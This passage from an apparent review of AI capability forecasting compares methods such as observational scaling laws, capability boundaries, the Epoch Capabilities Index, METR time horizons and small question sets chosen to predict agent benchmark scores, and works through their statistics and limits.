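|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date predicted scores better than computation did whenever there was an intermediate step, perhaps because it also reflects improvements in training methods. These comparisons are noisy, since few models are the best of their time and some test periods lasted only two months. They don't show how fast the errors grow over a year.

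Pimpale and colleagues predicted agent scores in two steps, first estimating a model's Arena rating from its release date and then its agent score from that rating. They used the Arena rating because leading models nearly always have one but often lack some benchmark scores. They ran 17 models with a simple scaffold on SWE-bench Verified and on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. For RE-Bench, which tests research engineering in machine learning, they used METR's results for eight models.

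Elicitation changed scores by more than any of the typical errors in the back-test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one. The researchers therefore made a low forecast for agents with little elicitation and a high one based on the best published results.

| Agent test | Low forecast, January 2026 | High forecast, January 2026 | When strong agents reach the target (95% interval) |
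|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | — | 1.0, the human expert level, in December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

The RE-Bench date is for agents with little elicitation, because no other results were public.

The high forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 87%, about six points above the 80.9% that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, one of the highest scores published before the forecast date. That gap is smaller than the method's typical error on ordinary benchmarks. Pimpale and colleagues had expected their forecasts to be too low, because their data mostly predated models that reason at length before answering. This one may have been too high because they assumed that scores can reach 100%. If some tasks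 have faulty checks, the true ceiling is lower, and a curve fitted with a 100% ceiling will overshoot near the top.

The method extrapolates the progress of the whole field, so two models released on the same day get the same forecast. A close forecast of the best score therefore doesn't show that the method can predict a particular model's score. Ruan and colleagues' approach is more relevant to deciding whether a new model is dangerous, because it uses that model's own results.

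### How far a given amount of computation can take a model

Forecasts based on training computation are more likely to succeed when one developer controls the whole training process. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found that a simple power law described how accuracy on several popular benchmarks improved with the training budget when the ratio of training text to model size was fixed. They predicted accuracy directly from the budget. Public models aren't trained as consistently, and two models built from the same base model can score very differently after different post-training.

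Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, dealt with this variety by predicting the best score that models can reliably reach instead of the average. For each amount of training computation, they estimated the score that 98% of post-trained models don't exceed. They call the resulting curve a capability boundary, and it has the familiar logistic shape:

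q(z) = y₀ + L / (1 + e^(−(a + bz)))

Here *z* is the logarithm of the computation used in pre-training, *q* is the boundary score, *y₀* is the lowest score on the curve, *L* is how far the curve can rise above that score, and *a* and *b* set where and how steeply the curve rises. The researchers used results for about 5,000 existing models and more than 2,000 that they tested themselves. They fitted the curve on models from one period and checked it on models from the next, using the same six ordinary benchmarks as Pimpale and colleagues.

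The boundary held on four of the six benchmarks: GPQA, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and two tests of reasoning, BBH and MUSR. On these, the share of newer models below the old boundary was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. Even a two-point error can mean that twice as many models as intended beat the boundary, 4% instead of 2%. A cruder boundary, which ignored computation and set the same limit for every model, had an average error of 3.6 points across all six benchmarks, compared with 2.2 for the logistic curve. The checks stayed within the range of computation that the earlier models covered, so they tested whether the relation lasts over time but not whether it extends to much larger models.

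The boundary drifted most on MATH Lvl 5, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and to a lesser extent on IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise instructions. Newer models beat the old mathematics boundary more often than expected. In a related analysis by model size, Zhang and colleagues estimated that the best attainable score for models with 13 billion weights rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Lvl 5 and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro between the earliest and latest dates in their data.

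Post-training seems to be a large part of the difference. Base models were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro, which left little room for post-training to improve their scores, but they were far below it on mathematics and instruction-following. A developer can therefore make a model much better at mathematics without making it much more knowledgeable, and a formula that predicted mathematics scores from knowledge scores in 2024 would badly underestimate the mathematics scores of many models today.

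Zhang and colleagues also repeated the principal component analysis on their own data. The first three components explained about 95% of the variance, close to Ruan and colleagues' 97%, but only the first rose clearly with computation. This fits the irregular second component in the earlier study. Computation can help forecast a model's general level, but the balance between knowledge, mathematics and programming depends on how the developer trains the model, so evaluators have to measure that balance directly.

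None of the six benchmarks is an agent test, so the four stable boundaries are weak evidence that agent scores will stay predictable. The weights from AgentBench and AgentBoard suggest that agent scores depend heavily on programming, and in one case on mathematics. Developers now use a lot of post-training to improve both, so a boundary for agent scores is more likely to drift like the one for mathematics than to stay stable like the one for knowledge.

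## A single index of capability and the length of task a model can complete

Ruan and colleagues could replace eight benchmark scores with three numbers because nearly every model in their table had scores on all eight. A table that covers many years and many kinds of test can't be nearly as complete. Developers stop reporting scores on saturated benchmarks, and the harder benchmarks that replace them don't separate older models, which all score close to zero. Epoch AI therefore uses whatever scores exist to place every model and benchmark on one scale.

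In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues fitted this scale to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 scores there would be if every model had taken every benchmark. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI updates as new scores appear, uses the same method with different units.

### How the index joins benchmarks that share few models

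The method assumes that a single number can describe a model's capability. It predicts a score from that number and two properties of the benchmark:

score(m, b) = σ(α(b) × (C(m) − D(b)))

Here *C(m)* is the capability of model *m*, *D(b)* and *α(b)* are the difficulty and slope of benchmark *b*, and σ(x) is the logistic curve 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). The slope is steep if the questions are all about equally hard, because a small gain in capability then lets a model answer many more of them. The slope is gentler if the questions range from easy to very hard.

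Suppose that every slope is 1 and that benchmark X has a difficulty of 0. An old model scores 73% on X, so its capability is 1, because σ(1) is 0.73. It scores 27% on benchmark Y, and σ(−1) is 0.27, so Y's difficulty is 1 above the model's capability, or 2. A newer model scores 73% on Y, so its capability is 3. It scores 12% on benchmark Z, and σ(−2) is 0.12, so Z's difficulty is 5. Although the two models have only Y in common, we can now calculate that their capabilities differ by 2. We can also predict scores on tests they never took. The newer model should score 95% on X, and the older one should score 2% on Z.

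The slopes of real benchmarks aren't known in advance, so one shared benchmark isn't enough. Ho and colleagues used only models with at least four scores, and estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by minimizing the squared errors, with a mild penalty for extreme values. Adding 1 to every capability and every difficulty wouldn't change the predictions, so they also had to choose a zero point. They gave WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI now sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

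The method is close to item response theory, which exam designers use to compare people who have taken different versions of a test. They estimate each person's ability and each question's difficulty jointly from a table of right and wrong answers. Ho and colleagues used average benchmark scores instead, because results for individual questions often aren't public. One drawback is that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence on the index, even though the models' answers would be the same.

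For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fitted model accounts for 81% of the variation on average. It does worse on the newest and hardest tests. Most AI models score near zero on these tests, where the curve is almost flat, so the researchers think they have probably overestimated the tests' difficulty.

The index includes agent tests such as SWE-bench Verified as well as tests of simpler capabilities, so its predictions of how well a model will do as an agent are based partly on other agent scores.

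### How METR measures time horizon

METR's time horizon measures capability in terms of the time a skilled person needs to finish a task. This is a more natural unit than an index value of 2.6 or 150, which has no meaning on its own. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure, and METR has since expanded the set of tasks.

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, which limits the effect of one very slow attempt. For example, times of one, two and four hours give a length of two hours. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid times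 and used an expert's estimate.

Each model attempts every task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

ln[p / (1 − p)] = α − β × log₂(t)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the task's length in minutes, and *α* and *β* are numbers fitted for each model. At a success rate of 50% the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β). If *α* is 4.2 and *β* is 0.6, the horizon is 2⁷, or 128 minutes. The same model would succeed 24% of the time on eight-hour tasks and 80% of the time on tasks of about 26 minutes, so a horizon at 80% success can be several times shorter than one at 50%.

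A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish them much faster. A model with that horizon may have a much better or worse than even chance on a particular two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

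The timings also come from people who are new to the task. Someone who already knew the project would often be faster, so METR thinks its task lengths probably overstate how long experts would take on similar work in their own jobs. Witkin objects that the people METR timed are a very small and biased sample. If they took twice as long as typical professionals on every task, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but horizons would still double at the same rate.

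Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR's method is a form of item response theory that uses a task's length as a stand-in for its difficulty. They checked how well this works by estimating each task's difficulty from the models' results. Difficulty rose with length overall, but it barely changed for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

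METR began to run out of long tasks, and in May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours, which is compatible with a model that can barely finish half a day's work or one that can finish more than a week's. The choice of tasks also affects the estimated trend. When METR (2026) replaced its original task suite with a larger one, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

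METR added much longer tasks in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. Horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with METR's original estimate of seven months for 2019 to 2025. On coding and optimization tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

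### Predicting time horizon from the index

Ho and colleagues checked whether the index could predict METR's time horizons. They fitted a straight line relating the index to the logarithm of time horizon on a random 60% of the models with both measurements, then tested it on the other 40%. The R-squared was 0.85, compared with 0.75 for GPQA Diamond alone and a median of 0.62 for the 18 benchmarks with enough data.

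R-squared can be converted into a rough prediction error, which is easier to interpret. If the models' time horizons are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 4 minutes and 137 minutes (METR's measurements for GPT-4 and GPT-5), an R-squared of 0.85 means that a typical prediction is too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5. The factor is about 1.7 for an R-squared of 0.75 and about 1.9 for 0.62. So the index predicts time horizon only a little better than one science test does, and a few hundred multiple-choice questions could provide most of its predictive power.

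Only about 26 models had both an index value and a horizon, which leaves around ten for testing, and single benchmarks had even fewer. FrontierMath reached an R-squared of 0.97, but on only about ten models in total, and Ho and colleagues warn that very high correlations are easy to get with so little data. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R-squared, which means its predictions were worse than guessing the average. A test of fixing software presumably contains some information about a model's ability to do long software tasks, so the negative result probably reflects how unstable these figures are.

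The random split also didn't test extrapolation, and release date alone would probably have done well, because horizons have grown so steadily.

The fitted line gives a formula for time horizon:

horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

GPT-4's capability is 1.60, which gives a task length of e^(3.69 × 1.60 − 4.58), or 3.8 minutes. The unit must be minutes, because the results would otherwise be wrong by a factor of 60.

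| Model | Capability | Horizon from the formula | METR's measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 3.8 minutes | 4 minutes |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 minutes | about 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes | 137 minutes |

The first two predictions are almost exact, and the one for GPT-5 is 32% too high. However, some of these models were probably used to fit the line. METR's measurements also depend on which tasks it uses. After METR enlarged its task suite, its figure for GPT-5 rose to about three hours by April 2026, according to Lee, which almost exactly matches the formula's prediction.

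For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the formula gives 8 minutes for the version released in June 2024 (capability 1.81) and 15 minutes for the October version (1.97). A difference of 0.16 in the index nearly doubles the predicted horizon, and an error of 0.1 changes it by about 45%. Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly more difficult for models in the range that includes both predictions. They suggest that a jump from 4 minutes to 15 may be a small improvement, so GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet may be closer in ability than their horizons imply.

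Later models allow a rough test of extrapolation. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of leading models was rising by 0.55 a year, which the formula converts into a 7.6-fold annual increase in time horizon. Starting from METR's original estimate of 137 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025, fifteen months of growth at that rate would give 29 hours in November 2026, compared with METR's figure of 27 hours.

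This agreement may be partly luck, because the index may not have kept growing at the old rate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, on the company's own version of the index. If the index for public models had sped up by the same amount, the formula would have predicted a horizon of about 210 hours, nearly eight times what METR found. The Anthropic estimate includes unreleased models, so public models may have improved more slowly. Alternatively, the formula may be out of date, with a given gain in the index now bringing a smaller gain in time horizon than it did in 2025. Epoch AI offers its own rule of thumb, that five points on the current scale correspond to a doubling of time horizon, only for the time of the index's launch.

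### Tasks that are hard to score

Even a perfect prediction of METR's horizon would mostly cover work that a computer can check. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that the index used for Anthropic has the same limit and may therefore exaggerate the real improvement. Developers can train models extensively on checkable tasks, because an automatic check can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. If progress on these tasks only partly carries over to other work, both the index and the horizon will rise faster than the abilities people care about.

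METR's November report tried to measure some of this other work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Tasks like these are hard to turn into a time horizon. Someone has to read and judge every answer, which limits the number of tasks and attempts, and the judges may disagree. A result of zero useful designs also can't show whether models are close to producing one or years away. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks, so the zero doesn't mean a lack of progress.

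Records of real work offer another comparison. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents completed research tasks without help:

| Estimated human working time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

A logistic curve through the two October figures crosses 50% success at a little over two hours, about a twelfth of the 27 hours that METR found for public models on its checkable tasks. The same calculation for March gives about 50 minutes, so this rough horizon doubled about every five months, somewhat more slowly than METR's. Two points per curve are too few for a precise estimate, but the roughly twelvefold gap from METR's figure is much too large for that imprecision to explain.

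Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar comparison at 80% success. The horizons he extrapolates from the index are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam concludes that the best-known charts of AI progress greatly overstate what models can do in practice, and that the gap is growing.

Part of the gap may come from how people estimate task length. METR times people who are new to the code. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows it, then a job that would take a newcomer ten hours might count as three at OpenAI, and an agent that could do it would appear to have a much shorter horizon. But this is unlikely to explain a factor of 33. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their success rates dropped substantially when reviewers judged the whole of their work instead of running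 automatic tests. The index and the horizon look fairly useful for predicting the rate of progress, but they can be wrong by a factor of ten or more when used to predict how long a real project a model can be trusted with.

### How time inflates correlations

The index works as well as it does because models that score high on one benchmark tend to score high on the others. Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between pairs of benchmarks and found a median of 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, so a benchmark's subject seems to matter surprisingly little.

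Epoch AI warns that some of this agreement comes from comparing models released years apart. METR's horizons, for example, cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. A 2025 model would outscore one from 2019 on nearly any test, so nearly any two tests would give the same ranking for that pair.

An invented example shows how strong the effect can be:

| Model | Quiz (%) | Agent test (%) |
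|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 20 | 12 |
| Old 2 | 25 | 10 |
| Old 3 | 30 | 8 |
| New 1 | 80 | 62 |
| New 2 | 85 | 60 |
| New 3 | 90 | 58 |

The Pearson correlation across all six models is 0.98. Within both the old group and the new group, however, the correlation is −1, so models that do better on the quiz do worse as agents. Rank correlation is less affected by the gap between the groups but is still 0.54. Someone choosing an agent from this year's models would get the best one by picking the model with the lowest quiz score.

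The example shows why a high correlation over many years is weak evidence about models of the same age, which developers and regulators usually have to compare, though no real benchmarks are known to be this extreme. A fairer check uses only models released within a few months of one another. The correlations will usually be lower, and less certain because there are fewer models.

### One underlying ability or many

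Improvement over time explains how the correlations can be so high, but not why models improve at everything together. Greg Burnham examines this question in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, using a principal component analysis of the scores behind the index. He found a general factor that had positive weights on all the leading benchmarks and accounted for about half the variance.

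Half is much less than the nearly 80% that Ruan and colleagues found. Burnham's benchmarks are more varied, include agent tests, and all date from 2023 or later. Burnham also had to estimate missing scores from those of similar models, which probably made the table look more regular than it is.

Burnham describes two possible worlds that would produce a general factor. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and each takes its own work to improve. Scores still rise together because developers do all of that work at once to meet customers' demand for models that can do many things.

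If the deep explanation is right, a high index score is a warning that a model may have dangerous abilities nobody has trained or tested. If the contingent one is right, the index can predict only abilities that developers have been working on. It would overestimate a model's skill at something no developer wants to improve, such as guiding a novice through making a weapon, and underestimate the skill of a model trained to do it. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialized model may get a low index score despite being very capable in its field, and now also calculates separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and hacking.

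Burnham's evidence for the contingent world is a second, much smaller component. It has positive weights on agent tests that involve office work and using a computer, and negative weights on tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, so Burnham named the component "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on agents that write software, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics.

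The Claudiness component is only weak evidence, because it was barely larger than one would expect from random data. But Ho and colleagues found the same pattern in a different way. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its index value would suggest, while several Claude models did worse than expected on GeoBench, which involves images. The component also separates agent tests from other tests, so a general index may miss part of the ability that people hope to predict with it.

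To tell the two worlds apart, Burnham suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual, with no examples in the training data, and checking whether scores on it follow the general factor. They should in the deep world but not in the contingent world, because there nobody would have worked to improve them. But outsiders don't know what developers put in their training data, so they can't be sure what is unusual for a model. Burnham also suspects that benchmarks attract more attention when leading models do badly on them, which would bias the choice of benchmark.

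Changing a model's training tests more directly whether its abilities are separate, and the results so far are mixed. O'Brien and colleagues' biology filter barely changed general scores, and Zhang and colleagues found much larger gains in mathematics than in knowledge. Both results are consistent with separate abilities. But Moonshot's model apparently gained hacking skill from general coding practice, which is not. Most plausibly, abilities are linked, and the links are weaker between less similar abilities. If so, a coding test should predict hacking ability fairly well, and a biology quiz should be a poor guide to both coding and hacking.

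### Why the comparison with human intelligence may fail

The idea of a general factor comes from psychology. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In later research reviewed in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), a single component typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance in people's scores, and it predicts school results and job performance. Acquired knowledge is one of the broad abilities that correlate with this component, so a test of general knowledge helps predict how well a person reasons, even though its questions require only memory.

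A knowledge test may be better evidence of general ability in a person than in a model, partly because people learn from limited experience. Two adults who went to similar schools have met many of the same facts, and the one who remembers more of them probably learns more easily. A model's knowledge depends much more on what its developer chose to include in the training text. A model may know the name of an obscure enzyme only because the enzyme appeared often in that text.

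Krakauer gives several other reasons for caution. Psychologists test people from a natural population, while each new model is an attempt to improve on earlier ones, which produces the inflation over time described above. Models from different companies learn from overlapping collections of internet text, so their scores may rise together. Developers also know the benchmarks and try to do well on them, which makes the scores less informative, just as an intelligence test would be less informative for a person who had practised the questions for months.

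Even in people, a general factor doesn't prove that a general ability exists. Krakauer separates the statistical pattern, which is well established, from the claim that one mental capacity causes it, which psychologists still dispute. Godfrey Thomson proposed early on that each test draws on many small abilities, and that scores correlate because any two tests share some of them. This explanation falls between Burnham's two worlds. It would explain why a skill carries over to similar tasks but not to very different ones.

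The general factor in models looks stronger than the one in people. In Krakauer's data, it accounts for 90% of the variance on five benchmarks across 19 models. Ilić and Gignac found about 66% in an earlier analysis of 591 models. They concluded that the benchmarks measure something more like achievement than intelligence, because they found a good match with acquired knowledge and little evidence of the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

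Krakauer also argues that the factor is weakening as developers specialize. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released since September 2024, when models that reason at length began to appear. If this is right, a simple test is becoming a worse predictor of other abilities as models become more capable. But the later group contains only four models, and with so few, a factor could easily account for 64% of the variance by chance even if the four benchmarks were unrelated.

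## Cheap test questions as substitutes for agent tests

Agent tests are slow and expensive to run. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one SWE-bench Verified task costs $1.19 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so running all 500 tasks costs about $595. Most short test questions cost less than a cent each. If a hundred short questions could predict the agent score, a developer could check a model repeatedly during training, and small research groups could afford to compare many models.

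Studies seem to disagree on whether simple test questions can predict agent scores. A study from late 2025 found that ordinary benchmarks were almost useless for this. Song and colleagues then predicted agent scores to within about four points from 100 questions. A later study of simulated banking tasks found that ordinary benchmarks helped a little but missed large differences between models.

### Models with similar knowledge and very different agent scores

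Base models, which have only been pre-trained, don't follow instructions reliably enough to take agent tests, so developers usually use general benchmarks to judge whether a model will make a good agent. In *APTBench*, Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025) checked how well this works by comparing the general benchmark scores of up to 12 base models with the agent scores of the same models after post-training, using results from developers' published reports.

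Six models that scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU differed by up to 30 points on SWE-bench Verified. GLM-4.5 scored below 80 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, but was about as good at fixing software as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3.1, which both scored above 92. Qin and colleagues also found that most correlations between five general benchmarks and four agent benchmarks were negative.

Read literally, a negative correlation means that models with better knowledge or mathematics make worse agents. That would be strange, since programming and either knowledge or mathematics had large positive weights in the work on observational scaling laws. Much of the explanation is probably range restriction, which means that a correlation shrinks when all the models in a comparison have nearly the same score. An invented example shows the effect:

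| Model | Knowledge quiz (%) | Agent test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| J | 30 | 8 |
| K | 45 | 16 |
| L | 60 | 30 |
| M | 75 | 38 |
| N | 85 | 58 |
| P | 86 | 40 |
| Q | 87 | 64 |
| R | 88 | 46 |

The Pearson correlation between quiz and agent test scores is 0.92 across all eight models but −0.14 among the last four. A straight line fitted to all eight predicts that R will beat N by only about two points on the agent test, because their quiz scores are so close. But each of the last four models scores 6 to 13 points above or below the line for reasons unrelated to the quiz, and those reasons determine how the four rank on the agent test.

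A standard formula gives the size of the effect, assuming a straight-line relation and errors that are equally large everywhere:

r(narrow) = u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

Here *r* is the correlation in the wide group, and *u* is the standard deviation of quiz scores in the narrow group divided by that in the wide group. If *r* is 0.9 and *u* is 0.1, the correlation in the narrow group is 0.2. With only a dozen models, a true correlation of 0.2 will be measured as negative about a quarter of the time.

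Range restriction can therefore explain why the correlations were weak, and chance can explain why some were negative. The number of negative correlations is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all come from the same dozen models, and one unusual model such as GLM-4.5 can make several of them negative at once.

Differences in how developers run the tests also matter more when models' scores fall in a narrow range. A two-point gap on MMLU may come from differences in the prompt. Agent scores depend heavily on the scaffold, and Qin and colleagues could keep it the same only where the published results allowed. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, upgrading the scaffold, test environments and token limits in February 2026 improved models' scores significantly.

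MMLU is still not useful for choosing among the six models, because their scores fall in a narrow range. The finding is evidence that MMLU can't separate strong models, but it doesn't show that knowledge is unimportant for agents.

Post-training also weakens the relation, because a base model's scores can't reveal how much its developer will later train it on agent tasks.

### Questions cut from agents' own work records

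Qin and colleagues addressed this by writing short questions that resemble agent work more closely. They took records of agents that had successfully fixed a bug, cut each record off after some step, and asked the base model to choose the agent's next plan. The wrong options were plans from later in the same record. In one example, the agent has just changed the code and should rerun the script that reproduced the bug. A wrong option is to check whether the change affects other tests, which is sensible but premature.

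In other questions, the model must identify the exact next command, the faulty code, or the one fix that works among several that failed. Another group covers setting up a software project, with wrong answers that omit, add or reorder steps. In total, there are 3,727 questions about software and 2,255 about web research. A base model can attempt them all because it only has to pick an option or continue a text.

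Scores on these questions had a positive correlation with the finished models' SWE-bench Verified scores, much stronger than MMLU's. This is plausible because the questions test part of the hard task. But the comparison with MMLU isn't entirely fair. At least four models from the earlier comparison are missing because their developers never released the base versions, and with so few models, their absence alone could change the correlation considerably. Some of the questions also come from SWE-bench Lite, which, like SWE-bench Verified, is a subset of the original SWE-bench. A model trained on these projects and their fixes would have an advantage on both tests.

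At least one of the scores is also obviously distorted. GLM-4.5 got 0% on writing the next command while fixing a bug, while the smaller GLM-4.5-Air got 27%, which put the smaller model ahead overall, 41.9 to 40.3. GLM-4.5 was among the best models on SWE-bench Verified, so the zero probably reflects trouble with the answer format or the very long input. The correlation became stronger when Qin and colleagues removed the questions with very long inputs, including this one, but they did this after seeing the results, so the stronger correlation needs checking on new models.

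Questions that closely resemble agent work can also fail to separate models. All 14 base models scored between 21% and 29% when choosing the test that correctly exposes a bug, while their scores ranged from 14% to 90% when choosing a plan for setting up a project.

### Choosing 100 questions out of 44,238

Song and colleagues searched 44,238 existing questions for the 100 that best predicted scores on each of four agent tests. The questions came from 19 ordinary benchmarks, including MMLU, GPQA and tests of programming, planning, instruction following and image understanding. The agent tests were SWE-bench Verified; SWE-bench Multimodal, where bug reports may include screenshots; SWT-Bench, where the agent writes tests that expose a bug; and GAIA, whose questions require browsing and other tools. The study used 14 finished models and took their agent scores from a leaderboard run by OpenHands,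 which uses the same scaffold for every model.

The method first selects questions by calculating the rank correlation between the models' results on each question and their agent scores. A question that the seven best agents answer correctly and the other seven get wrong has a very high correlation, while a question that every model answers correctly is useless. Negative correlations also count, so the method can choose questions that better agents tend to get wrong. The 100 questions come from two lists. One contains the questions with the strongest correlations. The other also takes into account how much each question contributes to the main patterns in the table of answers, which favours questions that reflect broad differences between models.

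The method then uses regression to give each question a weight, and adds up the weighted answers to predict the agent score. With 100 questions and only 14 models, infinitely many sets of weights would fit the scores perfectly, so the method penalizes large weights. It also fits the weights to many random resamples of the agent test's tasks, so that they depend less on which tasks the test included. Without this resampling, the rank correlation on SWE-bench Verified fell from 0.67 to 0.39, which suggests that predictions based on so few models are fragile.

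The researchers check the predictions with leave-one-out testing. They set one model aside, choose the questions and fit the weights using the other 13, and then predict the missing model's agent score. They repeat this for each model and average the 14 errors. They have to choose the questions again each time, because choosing them with knowledge of the missing model's score would make the errors misleadingly small.

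Such a check is necessary because a close fit does not guarantee accurate predictions for other models. The Lasso, a common alternative that selects questions and fits weights in one step, reproduced the SWE-bench Verified scores of the models it was fitted on with an error of 0.00 points. For models it had not been fitted on, the rank correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.15.

The results for Song and colleagues' own method were much better:

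| Agent test | Average error (points) | Rank correlation | Pairs of models in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.8 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.1 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90% |
| Average | 3.8 | 0.81 | 84% |

Predictions from just 25 questions had an average error of 4.0 points, and using 400 questions reduced it only to 3.3. Song and colleagues also tuned several settings, such as the balance between the two lists, to improve predictions for held-out models. If those were the same 14 models used to measure these errors, the true errors are probably somewhat larger.

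### How well guessing the average would do

An average error of 3.8 points is impressive only if the models' agent scores differ by much more than that. SWE-bench Verified has the smallest error in the table but also the weakest rank correlation, as expected if the models' scores were close together. OpenHands reports only a small gap on this test between Claude Opus 4.5 and several rivals, although Opus and GPT-5.2-Codex were clearly ahead across its full set of agent tests. Three months later, Michelini and Neubig found in *The OpenHands Index* that many models still did well on SWE-bench, while Claude was far ahead at software testing. So range restriction affects this study too, this time in the agent scores.

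A natural baseline is a predictor that ignores the questions and always guesses the average score of the other models. Song and colleagues don't report this baseline directly, but the Lasso with the strongest penalty they tried was apparently equivalent to it. Its rank correlation was zero, which is consistent with a penalty strong enough to shrink every weight to zero and leave only the average. Its error averaged 7.5 points over the four agent tests, and using the 100 questions roughly halves that.

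The improvement on SWE-bench Verified is harder to determine. The Lasso's best setting missed by 2.8 points, so guessing the average must have missed by at least that much, compared with 2.1 for the 100 questions. But that setting had a rank correlation of 0.15, so a method can miss by less than three points on this test and still give almost no information about which model is better. With only 14 models, even the correlation of 0.67 could reflect a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9.

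The 50% expected by chance, which Song and colleagues compare with their 84% of correctly ordered pairs, is also too low a baseline. Only one model in each pair is new, and the method is given the other's agent score. Someone who knew nothing about the new model could guess that it would score below any model in the top half of the 13 known models and above any in the bottom half. With 14 models, this rule orders 73% of pairs correctly. The method's 79% on SWE-bench Verified is only a little better, but its 90% on SWT-Bench is much better.

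### Visual puzzles as predictors of a text-only test

The method chose 100 questions for SWE-bench Verified, which involves no images. Of these, 29 were visual puzzles, another 34 came from a test of understanding pictures of web pages, and only seven tested writing code.

Song and colleagues explain that nearly all their models could already handle the coding questions, so those questions no longer distinguished between the models, while the visual ones still did. The same problem affects knowledge questions. MMLU is by far the largest source of candidate questions, but the published counts imply that at most 76 of the 400 questions selected for the four agent tests came from it.

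This explains why the method didn't choose coding questions, but not why visual puzzles should predict coding. Luck may be part of the reason. If each of the 44,238 questions ranked 13 models at random, several hundred would have a rank correlation stronger than 0.7 with any given agent test. But luck can't be the whole reason, because questions chosen by luck wouldn't help predict the score of a model that was left out when they were chosen.

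The visual questions may separate models that accept images from models that don't. Several of the 14, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder, process only text, whereas the models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also accept images. If those three companies' models also tend to do better as agents, perhaps because the companies spend more on training, a question about a picture will predict coding scores without testing anything that coding requires. Visual puzzles may also reflect the general factor that raises scores on most tests together.

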